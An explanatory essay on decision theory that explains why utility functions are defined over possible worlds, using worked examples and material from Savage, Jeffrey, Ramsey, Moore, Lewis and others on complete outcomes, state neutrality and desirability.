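# Utility functions over possible worlds: why outcomes are modelled as sets of worlds, and what follows for specifying values

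## What are possible worlds, propositions and utilities?

Decision theory studies how an agent's choices should fit its beliefs and desires. An agent here is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person. The field's central tool is the utility function, which assigns larger numbers to things the agent wants more. Many philosophers assign these numbers to possible worlds rather than to the objects people say they want, such as a cup of tea or a painting. A possible world is a complete way that everything could be, and an ordinary outcome, such as having a painting on the wall, is the set of all worlds in which it holds.

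When people desire something, they want the world to be a certain way, even if they seem to want an object. Wolfgang Schwarz's *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of someone who wants tea. She wants to drink it, and a certificate of ownership for a cup of tea in a locked safe would leave her thirsty. People also hope that it will not rain, or that a friend is happy, and these are not hopes for objects. Desires therefore have the same kind of target as beliefs, since both concern ways the world could be. A person can both expect and dread rain tomorrow, for example. This is the usual view in philosophy, though economists more often define utility over bundles of goods.

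### Worlds and sets of worlds

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Possible Worlds* introduces the idea with a woman, Anne, at her desk. Her situation is part of a larger one in her house, which is part of a larger one in her city, and so on past the galaxy. The series plausibly has a limit, a situation that includes all the others, and that limit is the actual world. Things could have gone differently, in small ways or large ones, and each complete way they could have gone is another possible world. The philosopher David Lewis wrote that in a world "anything at any distance is to be included," even the ancient Romans and the dead stars of the far future. In any given world, therefore, there is an answer to every question, including who wins the next election and how many hairs Caesar had on his head.

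Philosophers disagree about what possible worlds are. Lewis thought that other worlds are universes as real and concrete as this one, with no connection to it in space or time, while his opponents think worlds are abstract objects of some kind. Decision theorists can mostly ignore this disagreement. Schwarz, for instance, uses "possible world" to mean only a maximally specific proposition, and does not claim to explain what worlds or propositions really are.

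A proposition is something that is true or false, and the standard model identifies it with the set of worlds in which it is true. The proposition that it rains at a certain time is the set of worlds where it rains at that time. It is true if the actual world belongs to the set, and false otherwise.

Suppose an agent cares about only two things: whether there is a painting on her living-room wall next year, and whether she is free of debt that year. She is indifferent to all other differences between worlds, such as next year's weather in Lima. Her two questions sort all possible worlds into four groups.

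| Group of worlds | Utility of each world in the group | Credence in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Painting on the wall, free of debt | 10 | 0.1 |
| Painting on the wall, in debt | 2 | 0.3 |
| No painting, free of debt | 8 | 0.5 |
| No painting, in debt | 0 | 0.1 |

Her utilities measure how much she wants each world to be actual, and her credences measure how strongly she believes that the actual world is in a given group.

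The phrase "a painting on the wall" covers the worlds in the first two rows. Some of these have utility 10 and others have utility 2, so the phrase doesn't describe a single situation with one utility. "Free of debt" covers the first and third rows. Only the first row is in both sets, and it is the outcome "a painting on the wall and free of debt".

Logic turns into simple operations on sets in this way. For any propositions A and B:

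- "A and B" is their intersection, A ∩ B, the worlds that belong to both sets.
- "A or B" is their union, A ∪ B, the worlds that belong to at least one of them. "A painting or freedom from debt" covers the first three rows, including the row where she has both.
- "Not A" is the complement of A, every world outside the set. "No painting" covers the last two rows.

Adding a condition with "and" never enlarges a set of worlds, and adding an alternative with "or" never shrinks it. Two descriptions that hold in exactly the same worlds express the same proposition. For example, "neither a painting nor freedom from debt" and "no painting, and in debt" both describe the fourth row.

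The four rows also form a partition, meaning that they do not overlap and together they cover all the worlds. A smaller set can be partitioned too. The first two rows partition "a painting on the wall" according to debt, but one could also partition it by the painter's name or, much more finely, by the exact sum in the agent's bank account each morning. Dividing the rows further would be no use for this agent, because she values all the worlds within a row equally. Each row is what Schwarz calls a concern, a proposition that settles everything the agent ultimately cares about. His own example has the same structure as the table, with freedom from pain and the admiration of others in place of the painting and the debt. "A painting on the wall" is not a concern for the agent in the table, because it leaves open whether she has debts, which she also cares about.

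### Worlds, states and moments

Decision theorists also speak of "states", which usually cover much less than a possible world. This usage comes from the statistician Leonard Savage. In *Foundations of Statistics* (1972), he uses "the world" for whatever object the person is concerned with, perhaps a single egg or a dozen, and "state" for a description of that object "leaving no relevant aspect undescribed". If each of a dozen eggs may be good or rotten, there are 2¹², or 4,096, states. If exactly one of the eggs is brown, "the brown egg is rotten" is a complete state when only that egg is under study, but when all twelve are, it leaves eleven eggs unsettled and corresponds to a set of 2¹¹, or 2,048, states. Similarly, "a painting on the wall" leaves other facts about the world unsettled, so it corresponds to a set of possible worlds.

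Savage's list of objects that a person might be uncertain about ends with the whole past, present and future history of the universe. A state of that object would be close to a possible world in the philosophers' sense. Savage saw the appeal of using this largest world for every problem, but he found it vague and suspected that nobody could make it precise without losing its universality. He preferred small worlds suited to the problem at hand.

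Even a very detailed state, though, normally leaves out what the agent does. Johanna Thoma's *Decision Theory* defines states as conditions outside the agent's control that matter for what she should do. In Savage's example, a cook making an omelette has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth, still unbroken, that may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. The state is the condition of the sixth egg, and an act is formally a function that assigns a consequence to every state. If the egg is rotten, breaking it into the bowl ruins the other five, while breaking it into the saucer only leaves a saucer to wash. Knowing that the egg is rotten is therefore not enough to determine whether there will be an omelette. A possible world specifies the condition of the egg, the cook's choice and the resulting breakfast, along with everything else.

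In Savage's framework, agents have beliefs about states and desires about consequences. This division is optional if every proposition is a set of worlds. Buying a painting, having money in the bank and owning the painting next year are then all sets of worlds, and an agent can have both a belief and a desire about each.

In physics and engineering, "state" usually means the condition of a system at one moment, for example the position and speed of each of its parts at noon. Such a state changes as time passes. A possible world does not change, because it contains the whole succession of moments. The difference matters for what people want. A photograph of the agent's living room next June might look exactly the same in a world where a friend gave her the painting and in a world where she stole it. An agent who minds about theft needs a utility function that can tell those worlds apart, and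 a function defined on the photograph cannot. (The agent in the table happens not to mind.)

Savage's theory makes no formal reference to time, and he puts dates inside the description of an event. He would say that Lincoln's assassination in 1865 is an event that "obtains", rather than that Lincoln's assassination is an event that occurred in 1865. The example includes the words "next year" for the same reason. Without them, "there is a painting on the wall" would be true of a world at some times and false of it at others. A world by itself also doesn't specify which person in it is the agent, or what time it is now. Some philosophers add this information and call the result a centred possible world.

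### Credence and expected utility

A credence is a degree of belief on a scale from 0, for certainty that a proposition is false, to 1, for certainty that it is true. The standard theory requires credences to obey the rules of probability. The whole set of worlds gets credence 1, and if two propositions cannot both be true, the credence in their union is the sum of the two credences. The agent's credence that there is a painting on the wall is therefore 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4, and her credence that she is free of debt is 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6. Her credence that at least one of these is true is 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.9, not 0.4 + 0.6, which would count the first row twice. The table gives credences to groups of worlds because there may be infinitely many worlds, and then the right credence in any single one may well be zero.

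Credences and utilities come together in the rule for choice. An act's expected utility is the average of the utilities it might lead to, with each one weighted by the agent's credence in the state that would produce it:

EU(A) = P(S₁) · u(O₁) + … + P(Sₙ) · u(Oₙ)

Here S₁ to Sₙ are the states, and O₁ to Oₙ are the outcomes of act A in those states. Schwarz illustrates the rule with an agent deciding whether to eat a mushroom. The agent has credence 0.8 that it is a delicious paddy straw and 0.2 that it is a deadly death cap. A good meal has utility 1, death has −100, and going hungry has −1. Eating the mushroom has expected utility 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−100) = −19.2. Leaving it has utility −1 whichever kind it is, so the agent should leave it. "Expected" here means an average weighted by probability, so the word is a little misleading, since no possible outcome has a utility of −19.2.

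### What the numbers measure

Until the early twentieth century, most writers took utility to be a psychological quantity, roughly pleasure minus pain. Many people still use the word to mean welfare. In the theory of choice it has a wider meaning: an outcome's utility measures how strongly the agent is moved to bring it about, whatever the motive. Motives include bodily cravings, moral commitments, love, terror and the wish to be a certain kind of person. A soldier who knowingly accepts a painful death to save her comrades assigns high utility to their survival, though she will get neither pleasure nor welfare from it. Human beings may in fact only ever pursue their own good, but the definition of utility does not settle whether they do.

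An outcome can have high utility for a person even if she ought not to desire it. Schwarz describes a person in an abusive relationship whose strong desire to please her partner leads her to do things that degrade her. Her utility function records that desire. An observer can still hold that she ought to have different desires, and the model makes this criticism easier to state clearly by separating it from the question of whether her acts serve the desires she has.

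Schwarz argues that an agent's motives must somehow combine into an overall ranking, because she has to make one choice and cannot take one option on moral grounds and another on emotional grounds. This is his reply to the reasonable doubt that a single number can hold all of this, when one could imagine a moral utility, an emotional utility and several more. He grants that the precision of the numbers is an idealisation.

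However, a ranking alone is not enough to calculate expected utility. If death by mushroom had utility −2 instead of −100, the order of the outcomes would be the same, with a good meal best and death worst, but the expected utility of eating would rise to 0.4 and the agent should eat. The sizes of the gaps between utilities therefore matter, and we can define them using gambles. If the best row of the table has utility 10 and the worst has utility 0, then "no painting, free of debt" has utility 8 if the agent is indifferent between having it for certain and a gamble with a 0.8 chance of the best row and a 0.2 chance of the worst.

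The choice of 0 and 10 as end points was arbitrary, like the choice of numbers on a temperature scale, and Schwarz makes the same comparison with Celsius and Fahrenheit. Converting the four utilities as if from Celsius to Fahrenheit turns 10, 2, 8 and 0 into 50, 35.6, 46.4 and 32. Nothing about the agent has changed. The step from the second row up to the third is still three times the step from the third up to the first, and any two acts still compare as they did before. The best row no longer looks "five times as good" as the second, but that ratio was never a fact about her desires. The zero in the last row also doesn't mean that she is indifferent to that world. For similar reasons, we can't use the numbers to compare people. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains, two people can share every preference while one finds the options wonderful or terrible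 and the other finds them all rather poor.

The model took shape over about forty years. In 1926 the philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey showed how to measure an agent's degrees of belief and desire from its choices under uncertainty. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern rediscovered part of the idea and proved in 1944 that if an agent's preferences among lotteries with known probabilities meet a few conditions, the agent ranks those lotteries by expected utility. In 1954 Savage removed the need for known probabilities by deriving credences and utilities together from axioms about preferences among acts. In 1965 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey merged acts, states and outcomes into a single class of propositions, each with a credence and a desirability, so that even an outcome as incomplete as "a painting on the wall" could have a value.

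## Why must an outcome settle everything the agent cares about?

The expected utility rule attaches one number to each outcome and uses that number wherever the outcome appears. This works only if the outcome is equally good wherever it appears. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows what goes wrong otherwise with someone who is wondering whether to buy lemonade or cocoa for the weekend. She likes lemonade better when it is hot and cocoa better when it is cold. Suppose her utilities are these:

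| | Hot weekend | Cold weekend |
|---|---|---|
| She drinks lemonade | 10 | 3 |
| She drinks cocoa | 2 | 8 |

Now suppose she describes the outcomes as "I drink lemonade" and "I drink cocoa", so that each must have a single utility. If lemonade has utility L, buying it has expected utility P(hot) · L + P(cold) · L, which is just L. The same holds for cocoa. Her credences drop out, so the forecast can't affect her choice, and if lemonade has the higher utility, she will buy it even when she is certain it will be cold. With four outcomes instead of two, the forecast matters again. If p is her credence in hot weather, lemonade has expected utility 10p + 3(1 − p) and cocoa has 2p + 8(1 − p). Lemonade is better when p is above 5/13, or about 0.38.

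If she gave the short description "I drink lemonade" an average of 10 and 3, a sensible average would depend on how likely she thinks hot weather is. It would change with every forecast, even though her taste in drinks stayed the same. Such averages are useful, but the rule needs fixed utilities to calculate them from.

### State neutrality

Savage turned this requirement into an axiom, his third postulate or P3, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls State Neutrality. It concerns events, which are sets of states. An event is null if the agent is indifferent between all acts given that event, which normally means she is certain it won't happen. For any outcomes X and Y, and any event E that is not null, P3 requires that:

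Y is at least as good as X given E if and only if Y is at least as good as X.

The left side compares an act that yields Y throughout E with one that yields X throughout E. The right side compares getting Y whatever happens with getting X whatever happens. If the shopper expects heat, she ranks "I drink lemonade" above "I drink cocoa" overall, but she reverses the ranking given a cold weekend, which she thinks possible. This violates P3.

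The outcomes "I drink lemonade in hot weather" and "I drink cocoa in cold weather" don't have this problem. Each already includes the weather, so news about the weather cannot change their order. (They create another problem, because Savage's theory also requires an act that yields "I drink lemonade in hot weather" when it is cold.) If the shopper also cares whether she shares the drink with a friend who loves lemonade or one who loves cocoa, she must divide the outcomes again.

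Savage discusses a similar case. Before a picnic, a person can afford either a bathing suit or a tennis racket. He prefers the bathing suit, but would prefer the racket if he learned that the picnic was nowhere near water. This looks like a counterexample to P3. Savage replies that buying the suit is an act, and that its consequences are things like a refreshing swim with friends, not owning the suit. One possible consequence of buying the racket is sitting on a shadeless beach and fiddling with it while everyone else swims. He thought that carrying this kind of analysis far enough would eliminate all preference reversals.

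On this reading, P3 is partly a rule for describing outcomes. If news reverses a preference between two supposed outcomes, their descriptions have left out something the agent cares about. The rule also protects the natural inference that an act is better if its outcomes are better in every event. Baccelli and Hartmann (2023) show in *The Sure-Thing Principle* that P3 is equivalent to a dominance condition of roughly this form. With the short descriptions "lemonade" and "cocoa", a shopper who ranks lemonade above cocoa overall would have to conclude that lemonade dominates, since she gets the "better" drink in any weather.

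However, P3 detects an incomplete description only when the ranking of outcomes changes, and sometimes only the size of the gap between them changes. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, develops a case that Robert Aumann put to Savage in a letter. Mr Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her, and a decision theorist offers him bets on the result. In one version, her death would make him an ascetic who prefers less money to more. His ranking of sums of money reverses, which violates P3. In another version, he would carry on, but downhearted, and would value every dollar half as much. He still prefers more money to less whether she lives or dies, and his preferences satisfy all of Savage's postulates.

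Yet "$50" is still an incomplete outcome for the downhearted Mr Smith, because money is worth half as much to him if the operation fails. Suppose his credence that it will succeed is ½. A bet that pays x dollars on success is then worth ½ · x to him, and one that pays x dollars on failure is worth ½ · ½x, or ¼x. An observer who assumed that he values money equally in both cases would wrongly conclude that his credences are 2/3 for success and 1/3 for failure.

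Savage's remedy was to describe the outcomes as "$50 and the operation has failed" and "$50 and the operation has succeeded". Baccelli objects that this creates impossible acts, and that it rules out state-dependent utility by fiat, when P3 was supposed to be a condition that someone's preferences might violate. Insurance economists, for example, routinely let the utility of money depend on health. These are good objections if the aim is to infer a person's beliefs from his bets. But Savage's remedy seems right for stating what Mr Smith values, since he cares whether his wife lives and a sum of money doesn't specify that.

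### Wholes and their parts

The idea that value belongs to wholes is older than decision theory. G. E. Moore defended it in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903), arguing that we must not assume a whole is worth the sum of what its parts are worth. His example is the awareness of a beautiful object. The object has little or no value if nobody is aware of it. Awareness alone doesn't seem to be worth much either, since being aware of something dull may have no value. Together they make something very good. Heathwood (2013), in *Organic Unities*, asks whether a life is worth the sum of its days. The simplest answer is yes, but one might think that a life which improves is better than a life with the same days in reverse.

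Moore was writing about what is good in itself, which may differ from what an agent wants, but desires can have the same structure. For example, an agent can value lemonade and heat together more than one would guess from how much it values either alone.

Moore thought that when a part joins a valuable whole, the extra value belongs to the whole and the part keeps exactly the value it would have alone, just as two stones are two in number without each stone being two. But he accepted that a thing's existence can be far more desirable in some circumstances than in others. This is enough to cause the difficulty for someone choosing what to bring about, because she needs to know what else will exist.

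A person's enjoyment of a beautiful painting may be excellent, even if he spends the same afternoon ignoring a neighbour's calls for help. So the value of the enjoyment does not settle the value of the afternoon. Nor does the value of the afternoon settle the value of his life, which also affects other lives. We can be sure of having included everything relevant only when we leave nothing out, and a whole that leaves nothing out is a possible world.

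Frank Ramsey took this step in his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability". He first assumed that goods add up, which implies that someone who prefers an hour's swimming to an hour's reading will also prefer two hours' swimming to an hour of each. Ramsey called this absurd, although he allowed that the only trouble might be that swimming and reading are not ultimate goods, and that a second hour's swim, when one is tired, differs from the first. In the theory he then built, the agent chooses between entire courses of events, which he called "ultimate organic unities".

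Ramsey wanted to measure people's beliefs by offering them bets, such as a bet that yields one world if a proposition p is true and another if it is false. Such a bet is misleading if the person cares about p itself, as Mr Smith cares about the operation. Ramsey therefore relied on propositions he called "ethically neutral", a term that has nothing special to do with morality here. An atomic proposition (one not built from simpler ones) is ethically neutral for an agent if any two worlds that differ only in whether it is true are equally valuable to her. A compound proposition is ethically neutral if all its atomic parts are.

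How a coin lands is probably ethically neutral, in Ramsey's sense, for most people. If an agent prefers world α to world β, but doesn't mind whether she gets α on heads and β on tails or the other way round, then her credence in heads is ½. An outcome can also safely leave ethically neutral propositions open, because changing their truth one at a time never changes the value of the world.

Some philosophers reject the idea of organic unities, and *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities* casts doubt on Moore's principle. Without that principle, the argument for complete outcomes would be weaker, but part of it would still hold. Take the agent with the painting and the debts. A painting adds 2 to her utility whether she is free of debt (10 rather than 8) or in debt (2 rather than 0). If nothing she does now will affect her debts, she can compare her options by the painting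 alone. But if she might borrow money to buy the painting, she has to consider the debt too, because borrowing would take her from "no painting, free of debt", at 8, to "painting, in debt", at 2. If outcomes mentioned only the painting, she would count this loss of 6 as a gain of 2. So even when goods add up, an outcome has to include everything the agent cares about that her act might change.

### Every detail, or every detail that matters

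An outcome can settle everything the agent cares about and still leave almost everything else open. In his chapter *Utility*, Schwarz says that a proposition has uniform utility if all of its subsets have the same utility, so that the agent doesn't care how it comes true. The concerns of the previous section are the propositions with uniform utility. If someone's only basic desire is to be free from pain, and we treat this as all or nothing, then being pain-free and rich is exactly as good for her as being pain-free and poor. "I am free from pain" is therefore a concern, even though it is true in an enormous number of worlds.

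If she also wants to be rich, "I am free from pain" no longer counts as a concern, because its value now depends on what she believes. The more confident she is that she will be rich if she is free from pain, the more she wants to be free from it. The four combinations of pain or no pain with wealth or poverty keep the same utilities whatever she believes.

One of Schwarz's exercises shows why this distinction is useful. You want an invitation to a party. You no longer want one when you hear that Bob will be there, but you want one again when you hear that there will also be free beer. Suppose that staying at home has utility 0, an ordinary party 3, a party with Bob −2, and a party with Bob and free beer 2. These utilities can stay fixed while your desire for an invitation changes with your credences. "I am invited" is not a concern, because it leaves open who will be there and what there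 will be to drink.

Expected utility is the same whether we calculate it over concerns or over single worlds. Suppose a concern consists of three worlds with credences 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, each with utility 8. Taken separately, the worlds contribute 0.8 + 1.6 + 2.4 = 4.8. The concern as a whole has credence 0.6, so it also contributes 0.6 × 8 = 4.8. An outcome must therefore settle everything that matters to the agent, but adding further detail doesn't change the calculation.

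Philosophers often use whole worlds mainly because nobody can list an agent's concerns without already knowing what she cares about. If the agent with the painting came to care about theft, both rows with a painting would have to split in two, and an agent with other interests would need a different table. The set of possible worlds stays the same in both cases, and only the utilities change.

A single world is complete for every agent, whatever she cares about, because it can come true in only one way and so has uniform utility. If there are finitely many worlds, their utilities therefore represent all of an agent's basic desires, meaning what she wants for its own sake. But nobody can describe even one whole world, and Savage's small worlds are much easier to use for practical decisions.

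### Facts the agent never learns

An outcome has to settle more than what the agent will experience. Peter de Blanc describes an argument for the opposite view in *The Domain of Your Utility Function* (2009), a post on the forum LessWrong. According to this argument, the outside world can affect your decisions only through your mind, so the input to your utility function must be a state of your mind. You can therefore only choose between experiences you expect to have.

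De Blanc replies that this confuses your present mind with your future one. When you make a plan, you imagine various futures, assign a utility to each, and average the utilities. You do all of this in your present mind, but it doesn't follow that the utilities must measure what your future mind will feel. You could instead count how many people in each imagined future have ice cream cones, and your preferences would still satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.

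A commenter on de Blanc's post offers a case that separates the two views. Your best friend is dying, and you can use one of two pills. If he takes the first, he will recover, but you will believe for the rest of your life that he died. If you take the second, he will die, but you will believe he recovered and moved far away, and you will sometimes hallucinate pleasant conversations with him. The second pill gives you better experiences. The commenter expects you to choose the first, because you want your friend to be healthy, not just to believe he is.

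A hedonist, who thinks that people ultimately want only pleasure and freedom from pain, can reply that you choose the first pill because you could not bear, at that moment, to let your friend die. Another commenter on the post similarly says that people who die to save others enjoy thinking of themselves as the kind of person who would. This is hard to refute with examples, since some feeling accompanies nearly every choice. But the feeling would have to outweigh years of grief, and de Blanc doubts that human brains can fit so much satisfaction into a few moments, though he admits he has no good reference for this. If the hedonist answers that the feeling moves you without outweighing the grief, you are not choosing the future with the most expected pleasure.

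Hedonists can also say, as Schwarz notes, that people who sacrifice themselves expect, wrongly, to be better off for it. Even if this is true of all humans, a general theory of choice should cover imaginable agents like the soldier who dies for her comrades.

In a third reply, another reader of de Blanc's post argues that an agent has access only to its sense data, so any utility it can calculate must be a function of those data. This is true of what an agent can calculate, and it explains why people make mistakes about how well things have gone. But an estimate can depend entirely on your evidence and still be about something else, just as a doctor's estimate of your temperature depends on the thermometer reading but is about your body.

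The best-known case against the hedonist is Robert Nozick's experience machine of 1974, which would give you any experiences you liked while you floated in a tank. Many people say they would refuse to plug in. According to *Experience Machine* (2016), Nozick thought the case shows that hedonism is false and that well-being includes some connection with reality. That is a claim about what is good for a person, not about what she wants. People's refusals are also weaker evidence of what they want than they seem. Weijers argues in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* that the best explanation for them is status quo bias, an irrational preference for things to stay as they are. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* describes a wider trend of scholarship that has undermined confidence in the argument. The two pills are less open to the objection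 about status quo bias, since neither lets life go on as before.

The case for worlds holds even if the hedonist is right about herself. Her utility function would then give the same number to any two worlds in which she has the same pleasures and pains, but it would still be a valid utility function over worlds. A function over experiences is more restrictive. Someone may prefer a world where her friend lives to one where he dies, even if she would notice no difference between them, and no function of her experiences can give those two worlds different utilities.

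## How much is an incomplete outcome worth?

The phrase "a painting on the wall" covers worlds with utility 10 and worlds with utility 2, so its value should lie somewhere between 2 and 10. Where exactly depends on how likely the agent thinks each kind of world is if there is a painting. Richard Jeffrey turned this thought into a rule. If the agent has some credence in a proposition A, its desirability is

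Des(A) = Σ P(w | A) · u(w)

where the sum runs over every world w in A. The term P(w | A) is the agent's credence in w given A, which is P(w) divided by P(A). All the worlds in a row of the agent's table have the same utility, so we can add up rows instead of worlds.

Her credence of 0.4 in a painting is made up of 0.1 for being free of debt and 0.3 for being in debt. Given a painting, her credence that she is free of debt is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. Given no painting, it is 0.5/0.6 = 5/6. These weights, and similar ones for debt, give the following desirabilities.

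| Proposition | Calculation | Desirability |
|---|---|---|
| Painting | 1/4 × 10 + 3/4 × 2 | 4 |
| No painting | 5/6 × 8 + 1/6 × 0 | 6.67 |
| Free of debt | 1/6 × 10 + 5/6 × 8 | 8.33 |
| In debt | 3/4 × 2 + 1/4 × 0 | 1.5 |
| Anything at all | 0.1 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.5 × 8 + 0.1 × 0 | 5.6 |

"Anything at all" is the set of all worlds, so it is always true. Its desirability is what the agent expects the actual world to be worth before she learns anything more, which makes it a good benchmark for news. She would be glad to learn that she will be free of debt (desirability 8.33, above the benchmark) and sorry to learn that she won't be (1.5, below it).

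She would also be sorry to learn that there will be a painting on her wall, because that outcome is worth 4 to her, less than the 5.6 she currently expects. A painting makes things better by 2 whether or not she has debts, but it is also a sign of debt. Her credence in being free of debt is lower by 7/12 given a painting than given no painting, and freedom from debt is worth 8 to her. She therefore gains 2 and loses 7/12 × 8, or about 4.67, which explains why a painting is worth 4 and no painting is worth 6.67. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison that holds within each group reverses when the groups are combined.

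### Why the weights are conditional

When we ask how good A would be, we need to set aside how probable A is, because being unlikely doesn't make something undesirable. We therefore weight each world by the agent's credence in it on the supposition that A is true. If we used the agent's plain credence instead, "Painting" would get 0.1 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.6. Schwarz objects in *Utility* that this method would give every very unlikely proposition a value near 0, however wonderful or terrible it was.

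With plain credences, the ranking also depends on where we put the zero of the utility scale, which is arbitrary. With the utilities in the table, "no painting" (4) ranks above "painting" (1.6). Subtracting 20 from all four utilities changes nothing about the agent, but it reverses the order, because "no painting" then gets −8 and "painting" gets −6.4. With conditional weights, both desirabilities fall by 20 and the order stays the same.

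Jeffrey's rule has an equivalent form for two propositions A and B that cannot both be true:

Des(A or B) = Des(A) · P(A | A or B) + Des(B) · P(B | A or B)

For example, the outcome "a painting or freedom from debt" covers two cases. "Painting" has credence 0.4 and desirability 4, and "no painting, free of debt" has credence 0.5 and desirability 8. The outcome's desirability is the average of the two, weighted by credence, which is 4/9 × 4 + 5/9 × 8, or about 6.22.

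Schwarz uses a picnic to show why this is an average and not a sum. Suppose you like Alder Park and Buckeye Park equally. If desirabilities added up as probabilities do, you would be twice as pleased to hear that the picnic will be in one of the two as to hear that it will be in Alder Park, which is absurd. If you prefer Alder Park, the news that the picnic will be in one of them can't be better than news of Alder or worse than news of Buckeye. And if you think Buckeye is very unlikely, it is almost as good as news of Alder. One of the mathematician Ethan Bolker's axioms for preferences among propositions is that "A or B" must lie between A and B.

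The rule gives the same answer however we divide a proposition. The value of "anything at all" is 5.6 whether we compute it from "painting" and "no painting" (0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 6.67) or from "free of debt" and "in debt" (0.6 × 8.33 + 0.4 × 1.5). The parts can be uncertain prospects rather than complete outcomes. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, this is why Jeffrey needs only desirability, while Savage has to distinguish the utility of an ultimate outcome from the expected utility of an uncertain prospect.

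An agent who follows the rule can want two things together without wanting each one separately. Schwarz's example is breaking a leg today and receiving a billion pounds in compensation. The combination is good news for most people, but "I break my leg" is bad news on its own, because the compensation is so unlikely.

Schwarz also discusses Hans, who is convinced that there is a ghost in his attic and hopes it will be quiet tonight. He wants there to be a quiet ghost, which is puzzling because he would much prefer no ghost at all. Suppose that no ghost has utility 10, a quiet ghost 5 and a noisy ghost 0, and that Hans has credence 0.02 in no ghost and 0.49 in each of the others. If there is no quiet ghost, there is almost certainly a noisy one, so the desirability of "no quiet ghost" is only 0.02/0.51 × 10, or about 0.39, much lower than the 5 for a quiet ghost. If Hans stopped believing in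 ghosts, he would no longer want a quiet one, even if he felt exactly the same about ghosts.

### Which values change with belief

The agent's desire about the painting can change in the same way. Let q be her credence that she will be free of debt given a painting, and r her credence that she will be free of debt given no painting. Then

Des(painting) = 10q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + 8q

Des(no painting) = 8r

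A painting is good news as long as r exceeds q by less than 1/4. At present q is 1/4 and r is 5/6, so a painting is bad news. If a look at her accounts raised both to 0.9, "painting" would be worth 9.2 and "no painting" 7.2, and she would start hoping for a painting. The four utilities in the original table would not change.

The numbers 4 and 6.67 are a poor record of what she values, because they combine her tastes with her fears about money and go out of date whenever she gets relevant evidence. A better-informed friend who used them to act for her would be relying partly on her mistakes. If he knew the four utilities instead, he could combine them with his own, better credences.

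Desirabilities contain so much information about beliefs that we can calculate a credence from them. Schwarz derives the formula by applying Jeffrey's rule to "A or not A", which is the same proposition as "anything at all", and solving for P(A):

P(A) = (Des(anything at all) − Des(not A)) / (Des(A) − Des(not A))

For the painting, this gives (5.6 − 6.67)/(4 − 6.67) = 0.4, which matches her credence. The formula works whenever A and "not A" differ in desirability.

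If we can work out an agent's beliefs from her desires, the beliefs seem to be part of the desires. This may appear to refute David Hume, who held that beliefs and desires are independent. Hume wrote that preferring the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger is not contrary to reason, and he thought no discovery about the facts could show such a preference to be mistaken.

Schwarz answers that Hume was talking about basic desires. Someone who wants a hammer in order to hang a picture has a derived desire, which depends on believing that a hammer will help. The desirability of "painting" is partly derived too, because it reflects the agent's beliefs about debt. The utilities of the four rows express the agent's basic desires, and no calculation can recover a credence from 10, 2, 8 and 0 alone. Being able to calculate a credence once you also know the desirability of "painting"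 doesn't make the credence a kind of desire, just as the proportion of a bath that came from the hot tap isn't a kind of temperature, even though you can work it out from the temperatures of the bath and of the water from each tap.

The calculation also requires numerical desirabilities. An agent's ranking of propositions may not be enough to determine her credences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the same ranking can fit two credence functions that disagree even about which propositions are more probable.

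### Desire and belief about the good

Some of Hume's opponents think that a belief can motivate people without help from a separate desire. In Lewis (2009), in *Desire as belief*, an essay first published in 1988, the opponent's example is a department that must choose between two candidates. A member of the department might vote for someone simply because she believes that appointing that person would be good. Lewis, who sided with Hume, gave this view a precise form so that he could test it:

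Des(A) = P(A is good)

The equation should hold for every proposition A and every rational agent, whatever she learns. It requires a scale on which desirabilities run from 0 to 1, as credences do.

Lewis's argument assumes that learning that A is true does not change the desirability of A. Bradley and Stefánsson (2016) call this assumption Invariance in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*. If the utilities of worlds stay fixed, Invariance follows from Jeffrey's rule. When the agent learns that there is a painting, she rules out the worlds without one, and her credences in the remaining worlds grow by the same factor. Her credence in being free of debt given a painting is still 1/4, so "painting" is still worth 4, but the value of "anything at all" falls from 5.6 to 4.

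If both Lewis's equation and Invariance are true, learning A can't change the agent's credence that A is good, so A and "A is good" must be probabilistically independent. Bradley and Stefánsson reconstruct the rest of the argument with an agent who learns that at least one of the two is true. Suppose A is the proposition that the first candidate gets the job, and you have credence 1/2 in A and 1/2 in "A is good". If the two are independent, each of the four combinations has credence 1/4. According to Lewis's equation, the desirability of A is 1/2. Now you learn that either the candidate will get the job or it would be good if she did. This rules out the combination in which both propositions are false and leaves the other three with credence 1/3 each. Your credence that A is good has risen to 2/3. But the two combinations in which she gets the job are still equally likely, so your credence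 that A is good given A is still 1/2. The two propositions are no longer independent, so if Invariance is true, Lewis's equation can't hold both before and after you learn this.

The desirability of A depends only on worlds in which A is true, while your credence that A is good also depends on worlds in which A is false. Evidence can change the relative probabilities of worlds outside A without changing those of worlds inside A, so your credence can change while A's desirability stays the same. Hájek and Pettit (2004) add in *Desire Beyond Belief* that replacing Lewis's equation with near-equality or proportionality doesn't help, because evidence can drive the two sides far apart.

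Bradley and Stefánsson reply that Invariance is false in Jeffrey's own theory. In an earlier draft of their paper, *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015), they point out that Jeffrey gives "anything at all" a constant desirability, set at 0 by convention. This suits an interpretation that Savage suggested to him, on which the desirability of A measures how welcome the news of A would be. It is no news that something or other is the case, and once the agent is certain of A, A is no news either, so its desirability must also be 0. If you are almost certain to survive the day, you won't be excited to hear that you will, but you would be devastated to hear that you won't. The two values, weighted by your credences, must sum to 0, so if your credence in surviving is 0.999 and the news that you will is worth 1, the news that you won't is worth −999.

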